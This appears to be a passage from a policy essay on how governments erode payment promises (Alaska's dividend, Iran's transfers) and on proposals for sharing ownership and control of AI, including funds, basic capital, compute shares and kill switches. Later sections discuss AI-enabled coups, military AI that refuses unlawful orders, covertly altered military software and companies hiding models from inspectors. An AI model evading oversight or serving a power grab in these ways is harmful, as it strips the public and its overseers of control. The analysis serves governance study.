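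Voters have tried to get the old dividend back. In 2018 they elected Mike Dunleavy governor after he promised to pay it in full. He put the full amount in all eight of his budgets, the Juneau Independent reports, and the legislature rejected it each time. Alaska has no income tax, so the money for a bigger dividend has to come from savings or from services such as schools and roads. In April 2026 a House committee proposed about $3,800 a person, which would have taken nearly half of the state's $3 billion reserve, according to KYUK's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026). Senate leaders wanted $1,000. A smaller dividend also suits people with high incomes, who would pay most of an income tax if the state introduced one. Nearly universal support has kept some payment going since 1982 but hasn't protected its size.

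The fund's principal has been much safer. The whole fund was worth $86.3 billion in early 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Releases the 2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026). Politicians can't spend the principal without a constitutional amendment, which needs the approval of two thirds of each house and a majority of voters. They also have a reason to leave it alone, since its earnings now pay for much of the state government.

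Walker ran for governor again in 2026 and, Stone (2026) reports in *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program*, offered to buy out the dividend with a final payment of $10,000. For someone who expects $1,200 a year for ever, accepting makes sense only if their discount rate is above 12%, they plan to leave Alaska, or they expect politicians to keep cutting it. Walker wanted to ask the next year's applicants whether they agreed, so current residents could have sold a payment that future residents would otherwise receive. Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins won the election, and Keithley (2026) notes in *The fiscal amendment* that he would consider protecting the dividend in the constitution as part of a wider compromise.

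### Iran's cash payments

Iran's payments lost value even faster, although the government kept making them. In December 2010 it sharply raised the prices of fuel and bread, which it had subsidised for decades, and began to pay people about $45 a month each. This was more than a quarter of a typical household's income per person. The payments directly reduced poverty from 22.5% to 10.6%, according to studies cited by the Economic Research Forum. People cared a great deal about being included. Brookings' *Iran* describes a small, noisy crowd in Tehran protesting about missing applications while thousands marched for the opposition a few blocks away.

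The government had promised more than it collected from the higher prices. It printed money to cover the gap of about 25%, and this helped push inflation to 35% in 2013 (Economic Research Forum, 2017). International sanctions made the currency crisis worse. Prices rose by 136.5% in five years while the payment barely changed. The Economic Research Forum says the payment lost nearly half its value, but a fixed payment would have kept only 42% of its original value, so the loss was probably somewhat larger. In effect, recipients paid for part of their own transfers through higher prices.

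Salehi-Isfahani concludes in *Iran's Subsidy Reform from Promise to Disappointment* that such transfers must pay for themselves rather than depend on the general budget. That would have avoided printing money, but the payment would still have lost value unless it rose with prices. Another column from the Economic Research Forum (2018) proposes ending payments to the richest 40% and giving the money to the poorest 40%. This would roughly double what the poor received and restore most of the original value, but it would also give the most influential people less reason to defend the programme.

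### How a claim ends

A government can get out of a promise in at least five ways, and only some require it to admit what it is doing.

| How the claim ends | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal | The government removes the promise from the law | India's purses in 1971 |
| Reduction | It openly pays less | Alaska's veto in 2016 |
| Inflation | It pays the same sum, which buys less | Iran after 2010 |
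| Dilution | More claimants share the same pool | More Alaskans sharing the dividend |
| Non-enforcement | The law stays, but officials don't apply it | Alaska's formula since 2016 |

Dilution did little harm in Alaska. The number of people paid rose from 470,897 in 1982 to 624,489 in 2024. That would have cut each payment by a quarter if the pool had stayed the same size, but the fund grew much faster than the population. Dilution could do far more harm to a shareholder. Suppose a public fund owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, and the company issues another 100 to insiders for almost nothing. The fund's stake falls from 10% of the company to 5%.

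The quieter methods can also cost the recipient more than the risk of open repeal. Suppose a government promises $1,000 a year for ever to someone who discounts the future at 3% a year. If the payment is certain and keeps up with prices, the promise is worth about $33,000 today. With a 5% chance of repeal each year, it would last twenty years on average, about as long as India's purses, and be worth about $12,000. If it is never repealed but the payment stays at $1,000 while prices rise by 10% a year, it is worth only $7,500. Someone negotiating such a promise should care at least as much about the adjustment for inflation as about how hard the law is to repeal.

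### What the longer-lasting promises had in common

Britain's promise to its lenders lasted longest. The government paid interest on its undated bonds until it redeemed the last of them in 2015, and part of that debt went back to the eighteenth century. It had a strong reason to keep paying because it nearly always needed to borrow again. Lenders received every payment they had been promised, but the payments were not adjusted for inflation. British prices rose about a hundredfold between 1900 and 2015, so a family that held the bonds throughout and spent the interest lost about 99% of the purchasing power of its capital.

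Large numbers of voters can protect a payment even without a constitutional right. In 1960 the US Supreme Court ruled against Ephram Nestor, a former Communist whom the government had deported and whose Social Security pension it had stopped. The court held that workers don't have a property right to future benefits. Congress could therefore cut all pensions, but since the 1970s it has raised them automatically with prices. When it did reduce benefits in 1983, by raising the retirement age, it spared people who were close to retiring. Nestor, who had no vote and few sympathisers, lost his whole pension. Alaska's dividend also has many voters behind it, but Alaskans who lose part of it still have their wages, whereas many pensioners have little else to live on.

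Keeping assets outside the yearly budget also seems to help. Alaska's legislature has left the principal alone for fifty years but has changed the dividend almost every year. A proposed AI dividend that legislators set annually would be exposed to the same changes from the start. Avoiding an annual vote isn't enough, however. The princes' purses weren't subject to one, but the princes had no control over the money that paid for them.

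This evidence is very thin because it comes from a handful of well-known promises in countries that differ in almost every respect. The protections also overlap, so it is hard to know which ones mattered. For example, the principal of Alaska's Permanent Fund is protected by a constitutional clause, by voters who benefit from the fund and by politicians who rely on its earnings. All of these governments also still needed workers.

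Whether a promise lasts may depend more on whose agreement the government needs to break it. England's lenders had seats in Parliament, and Alaska's voters can refuse to open the fund. India's princes had a constitutional guarantee, but Parliament could remove it without their consent. A referendum requirement might therefore protect a large population better than a guarantee that legislators can change by themselves, as long as whoever commands the armed forces respects the result.

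## Proposals for sharing the ownership and control of AI

Programmes that pay everyone the same amount this year can differ greatly in how easily a later government could end the payments. This difference matters more as labour loses its value, because people who lost the payments would have little left to bargain with. A proposal for sharing the gains from AI therefore has to specify who controls the AI as well as who gets the money.

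### How much control each proposal would give

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank the main proposals by how much control people would get over the capital, leaving aside how much to redistribute. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots that can do nearly all human work. Philanthropy, in which the owners of the machines choose to give money away, gives people the least control. A basic income gives people cash but leaves them only their votes to influence the owners. With a public wealth fund, the state owns shares and can vote them. Universal basic capital puts shares in people's own names. The most control would come from a hypothetical "kill switch" that lets each person direct, shut down or even destroy a machine they own.

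Trammell and Ho concede that control can't be neatly measured on a single scale. A democratic fund that voted its shares aggressively might give citizens more say than millions of small holdings would. The table compares three of these proposals and a fourth that would share out computing power.

| Proposal | Who holds title | Who has effective control | What would end the claim | When people would notice |
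|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital tax with cash payments | Existing owners | Existing owners | A budget vote, or payments that lag behind growth | At once if payments stop, perhaps never if they lag |
| Public wealth fund | The state | The fund's managers and whoever appoints them | A law that opens the fund, or new managers | At the next honest set of accounts |
| Universal basic capital | Each person | Company managers, and shareholders if they vote together | A law cancelling the shares, or new shares for insiders | At once for a cancellation, later for dilution |
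| Shares in computing power | The operator owns the chips and each person has a right to use them | The operator | Cutting off access or slowing it down | Within minutes for a cut-off, later for a slowdown |

Jacobs and Imas (2026), in their essay *Economic Policy for AGI*, also separate income from control. They evaluate eleven policies on agency and democratic empowerment, welfare and resilience, feasibility, and durability across different scenarios, so a policy can do well on welfare and badly on agency. A Google DeepMind paper with the same title assesses 24 measures with an automated method and recommends building on a negative income tax, which pays people whose income falls below a threshold. If the state guarantees $20,000 a year and withdraws 50 cents for each dollar earned, someone who earns $10,000 gets $15,000 from the state, and someone who loses that job gets the full $20,000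 without waiting for a new law. The policy therefore suits an uncertain transition, but people who lived on it would own none of the machines. Both documents come from people at a company that would pay a good deal of any tax on AI, though the DeepMind Institute, which published the essay, says its pieces are not Google's official view.

### Taxing capital and paying cash

Governments that rely on taxing wages would need something else to tax. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, prove that the most a labour tax can raise, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share of income approaches 100%. Their first replacement is a tax on consumption. A constant 25% tax on everything people buy reduces what their wages and existing wealth can buy by 20%, so it is equivalent to a 20% tax on wages plus a one-off 20% tax on existing wealth. (In general, a consumption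 tax of *t* is equivalent to a rate of *t*/(1 + *t*) on both.) Rich owners pay the tax when they spend, but it doesn't reduce the reward for new investment.

A consumption tax would stop working if AI systems used most of their output to build more AI, because people would consume too little of it to tax. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the AI systems' capital directly. They treat this as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a growing stock. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, around 4%. If the capital were worth $1,000 trillion and earned 30% a year, the tax would raise $40 trillion, about 13% of that income, and the capital would still grow by 26%. But someone would have to be able to collect the tax from systems that ran the economy by themselves.

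How much a tax on AI raises also depends on which part of the industry is taxed. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) points out that software can be copied onto all available hardware. In the paper's model, computers and robots therefore become the scarce input, and their owners receive nearly all income. A "token tax" on the use of AI models might raise a lot at first, but the income it taxes would shrink towards zero as a share of the economy.

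Growiec and colleagues also find that a tax on capital can produce the same distribution of income as universal basic capital while leaving ownership unchanged. Suppose a person owns capital *k*, the average person owns *m*, and capital earns a return *r*. If the state taxes capital income at rate *t* and divides the money equally, this person's income is (1 − *t*)*rk* + *trm*. If the state instead takes a fraction *t* of everybody's capital and divides the shares equally, the person's income is the same.

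If one person in a society of 100 owns everything and earns $10 million a year from it, a 40% tax shared equally among all 100 gives each person $40,000 and leaves the owner with just over $6 million. Dividing 40% of the shares equally produces the same incomes. With a 100% tax, everyone has the same income, although one person still holds title to every machine.

The two policies differ in how easily they can be ended. The legislature can end the tax by repealing it, and the owner then receives the full $10 million again without any shares being transferred. Growiec and colleagues also expect owners to lobby for a cash payment that grows more slowly than capital income. If capital income grows by 10% a year and the payment by 5%, the payment falls from 40% of capital income to about 16% in twenty years. The payment itself would still be 2.7 times its original size, so many people would probably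 feel that the programme was doing well.

Trammell and Ho think the fear that cash payments won't last may be too fatalistic, and like Bruenig they point to today's pensions and disability benefits. They also suggest why the rich keep paying. If one rich person evades tax, the others in effect act against that person by paying the taxes that fund the courts, and they pay partly because the same courts would pursue them if they didn't. This is a decent explanation of why individuals don't cheat, but the courts give less protection if the rich decide together to pay less.

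Owners can also move their capital abroad. The usual proposed solution is a common international tax, but each country would be tempted to undercut it. Growiec and colleagues mention a more practical idea from Garman, which is to base companies' contributions to a basic-capital fund on their domestic sales. A company that moved its head office to Dubai but made 40% of its sales in the United States would still owe a contribution there. Under full automation, though, sales to ordinary people would depend on the payments they received, and sales between automated companies would be easier to move abroad.

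### A public wealth fund

A fund that owns shares in a company doesn't lose its income when the company moves abroad, because the company owes dividends to its shareholders wherever it is. But the fund then depends on another country's courts. Foreign governments can also freeze its assets, as Western governments did in 2022 with about $300 billion of Russia's reserves. A small country that owned part of every AI company in California would keep that wealth only as long as the US government allowed it to.

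The United States has begun acquiring company shares without creating a fund to hold them. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, report that the Commerce Department demanded 10% of the chip maker Intel while retiring a Biden-era grant. By July 2026 that stake was worth five times what the government had paid. The administration has since announced deals with more than two dozen companies. Wilkins and Tucker support public ownership but complain that the public had little or no say in these decisions. For now, a few officials effectively control the shares the government owns.

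Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a public wealth fund for AI. Opponents of public shareholding range from free-market conservatives to the left-wing economist Robert Reich, who likened the Trump administration's stakes to Nazism. Wilkins and Tucker reply that most countries in Europe and Asia own parts of companies, including Volkswagen. The German state of Lower Saxony has a fifth of Volkswagen's votes and can block major decisions, which need more than four fifths. A public stake can therefore bring real control if the company's rules give a minority owner a veto.

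Governments are also tempted to spend these funds. Ireland set up a pension reserve in 2001 and barred withdrawals before 2025. When its banks collapsed, the government changed the law and put about €20 billion of the reserve into two of them. The state later got much of the money back, and saving the banks may have been the right decision. But a government that badly needs money can change an ordinary law more easily than a constitutional protection like Alaska's.

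### Universal basic capital

If people could sell their shares, many would, and the shares would end up with whoever had money to buy them. Growiec and colleagues therefore think that people should not be able to transfer or accumulate them. American Indian policy offers two precedents. From 1887 the government divided reservations into family plots, which the owners could not sell for 25 years. In 1906 Congress let officials lift the ban early, and by 1934 the families had lost roughly 27 million acres through sales, debts and unpaid taxes. In 1971 Congress settled Alaska Natives' land claims by giving them shares in new corporations that owned the land, and banned sales of the shares for twenty years. Before the ban ran out, Congress extended it indefinitely, but let each corporation's shareholders vote to end it. Alaska Natives and their heirs still hold the shares. The Alaskan design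 has worked better so far, probably in part because the owners decide when the protection ends.

Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons why the state shouldn't just hand out cash and let people buy shares if they want them. First, people used to living on wages may save too little. Second, a large fund may be able to buy into private firms closed to small investors. Third, one person's sale can harm others, because in a world of self-replicating drones, a few people who bought up most of the capital could dominate everyone else. Trammell and Ho compare this argument with the American founders' belief that widespread gun ownership protected people who had no gun. The third reason is the strongest case for banning sales, since it applies even if every seller makes an informed choice.

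Holding an account in one's own name gives little protection against a legislature. In October 2008, Argentina's government announced that it would take over the country's private pension accounts, which belonged to millions of people and held well over $20 billion. Congress approved the takeover about a month later, and the account holders got claims on the state pension in return. They knew what was happening, but a few private firms held all the assets, and one law was enough to transfer them.

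*Keeping capital is the challenge*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that cheap, convincing forgeries could leave small investors unable to prove what they own or check that they receive the income from it. States and large companies might carry on as before. Independent registers would help, especially if people kept signed copies of their own entries, but courts would still have to accept those copies.

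A one-off gift of shares in today's AI firms would leave out companies that don't exist yet, a weakness Beren also sees in index funds. Garman's version avoids this by requiring large firms to transfer part of their market value to a fund, which then issues equal "supershares" to everyone.

The kill switch would let owners withhold output by shutting machines down. If a quarter of the country's machines had switches and their holders all used them, output would fall by up to a quarter, much as it does in a strike. But owners could build machines without switches. If every machine had one today, and capital then grew by 30% a year with no new switches, machines with switches would be about 27% of the total after five years and 7% after ten. Switches would also attract hackers and blackmailers. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and offer it mainly to show how far control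 could go.

### Shares in computing power

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested in 2024 that everyone might get a share of a future model's computing power, to use, sell or donate. If people can sell their share, most will probably sell to the highest bidder, and the scheme becomes a cash payment that varies with the price of computing. If they can't sell it, they may have little productive use for it, because large companies would do most things more cheaply. They could still use it to check official accounts, challenge a government decision in court or organise a campaign. Computing power therefore has a political value that cash has only while somebody is willing to sell the same services.

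Another proposal, included in a survey by Growiec and colleagues, is for the state to issue permits for computers and robots. In one possible version, the state gives each of 100 million adults a permit to run one AI chip, and a company with 10 million chips has to rent 10 million permits directly from them. Permits would also give the state a reason to count chips, which would make a secret build-up harder. But if the state doubled the number of permits and companies didn't need the extra ones, the rent could fall to almost nothing, and the government could still say that it had taken nothing because people would keep their permits.

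A person with a right to computing time depends on the operator of the data centre, who can cut off access or quietly supply a worse model. A computer at home would avoid this, but it would soon be out of date. Cooperatives or cities could run their own data centres, which would at least prevent one company from cutting everyone off.

### Dividing control of AI and armed force

All these claims depend on someone enforcing them, so some proposals try to share control of the AI systems that would do the enforcing. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, for example, want military AI that would refuse unlawful orders. The state would own the machines, but whoever could change their software would effectively control them, and a legislature could get round the refusals by changing the law. The public might not notice altered software until the machines carried out an order they should have refused.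 Courts could detect it sooner by regularly testing the machines with mock orders, and the law could require several institutions to approve each update.

One advantage of human soldiers is that they differ from each other. Suppose a coup needs ten officers, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 35%. If the coup instead needs ten copies of one AI model with the same 10% chance of refusing, the chance that none refuses is 90%, because either all the copies refuse or none do. This is a good reason to use several models from different developers, even if one of them is a little better than the rest.

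One objection is that machines that can refuse orders may refuse the wrong ones, perhaps during an invasion. Another is that this gives AI systems a say in politics. The reply is that refusal is a much smaller power than command, since a machine that only declines to act can't seize anything. This reply would be weak if the machines could also decide whom to defend, so their instructions would have to allow refusal without allowing that choice.

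That separation gets harder to maintain as the machines take on more judgement.

Another proposal is to divide computing power and armed force among several holders, such as the national government, the states or provinces, and private companies. Suppose there are five holders, each with a 10% chance of wanting to seize power, and a seizure needs three of them. If they decide independently, the chance that enough of them want to is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single holder. But the chance that at least one of the five wants to seize power is 41%. Division helps if one holder can't do much harm alone, but it could be disastrous if any one of them could release an engineered plague.

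Sudan shows the danger of dividing armed force. Its ruler Omar al-Bashir built up a second army, the Rapid Support Forces, partly to protect himself from the regular one. In 2019 the two forces removed him together, and in 2023 they began a war against each other that has driven more than 10 million people from their homes. The United States has had a milder version of the problem. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a school in Little Rock, and President Eisenhower took command of the Guard away from him. A state force isn't really independent if the president can take it over with one order. Eisenhower did so to protect the students' rights, but a president with worse aims could use the same power.

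Divided control can also give way to the demand for speed. After the Second World War, Congress gave custody of American nuclear weapons to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The armed forces argued that they couldn't respond to a surprise attack if they had to collect the bombs first, and by the early 1960s they held most of the stockpile, even though the commission still existed. Military AI would put more pressure on any rule requiring a second institution to approve its use, because decisions would have to be faster. Such a rule might last longer if it covered software updates and large deployments, which can wait a day, but exempted individual acts of defence.

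### Elected oversight of AI developers

Private companies build the most capable AI, so voters might want a say in what those companies do before the technology reaches an army or a ministry. An elected government could appoint inspectors with access to unreleased models, or hold a "golden share", which would let it veto certain decisions. Britain has golden shares in the engine maker Rolls-Royce and the arms company BAE Systems. Shareholders would still own the companies, and managers would still run them day to day. A company could evade this oversight by hiding its best model from the inspectors or lobbying for a weaker inspection agency, and the public might learn of either only from a whistleblower.

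The more serious danger is that a government could use its oversight to take control. A president who appointed all the inspectors might learn what the most powerful systems could do and then order the company to serve him. To make this harder, the law could give the opposition some of the seats and let inspectors report directly to the legislature and the courts. Volkswagen shares power more widely than most companies, because its workers elect half of its supervisory board. Under full automation, a similar AI company would have no workers, so it would have to give those seats to others, perhaps to publicly elected representatives.

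Companies can also commit in advance to sharing exceptional profits. Korinek and Lockwood list these voluntary promises, called windfall clauses, among the preparations for an AI economy. A company with a one in fifty chance of enormous profits gives up little by pledging part of them, but the pledge becomes expensive once the profits look likely. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. In 2025 it dropped the caps, and the non-profit received about 26% of the shares instead. OpenAI made the change after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so it couldn't act entirely alone, but the public had no vote.

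### Acting while people still have bargaining power

People can demand any of these arrangements more effectively while others still need their work. Suppose a general strike would cost owners 60% of output today, this figure falls by six percentage points a year, and workers must be able to threaten a loss of at least 30% to get a law passed. They would keep enough leverage for five years, so if the legislature takes four years to act, they have to start within one. Amodei (2026) writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to pass a law, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacenter.

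How urgent this is depends on how fast automation proceeds, and informed people disagree widely about that. Amodei thinks AI of this kind is likely if current trends last only another year or two. Acemoglu told the journalist Benjamin Guggenheim (2026, *AI's Economic Reckoning*) that AI would probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade. If Acemoglu is right, most workers would still have jobs in 2036 and voters could try a policy and correct its mistakes, whereas they might get only one attempt if Amodei is right. By July 2026, more than 200 economists and prominent figures in AI were nevertheless calling for action.

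Shares are also cheaper before the boom. A government that waited until Intel's price had risen fivefold would have paid five times as much for the same 10%. Intel is a favourable example, since other companies' shares fall. Korinek and Lockwood argue more convincingly that public or universal shareholding works as insurance. Suppose a fund spends $1,000 per person on AI companies. If AI replaces most work, the shares might be worth $5,000 when people need the money most. If AI falls short of expectations, they might be worth $500, but people would still have their wages.

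Acting early has drawbacks. Amodei concedes that the right policies were hard to design while AI's radical effects hadn't yet appeared. Korinek and Lockwood would delay taxing computers and robots until AI systems dominate the economy, because taxing them earlier would discourage useful investment. They would start with funds and basic capital, along with better systems for collecting consumption taxes. This order also makes political sense, because owners have less reason to oppose a fund that buys shares at the market price than a tax that takes part of their income.

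Preparation may matter even if no law passes in time. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 policy games at the research organisation RAND, in which participants had to respond to severe economic disruption from AI. The games focused on what governments would need to have ready before legitimacy, economic stability and technical control came under threat. A country that already has a register of citizens' shares and a way to pay everyone can expand both in a crisis, while a country with neither would have to build them as owners gained power and workers lost it.

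Trammell and Ho expect technology to create more ways to distribute control over machines, but they warn that the range of politically feasible options may eventually shrink. People who act early can't know which option will work best, so it seems wise to ask for several that would fail in different ways, such as a fund that can be opened only by referendum, shares held in people's own names, and military software that no single office can change. A hostile government would then have to defeat each one separately, and people would learn of the threat from the first attempt, while they still had the other protections.
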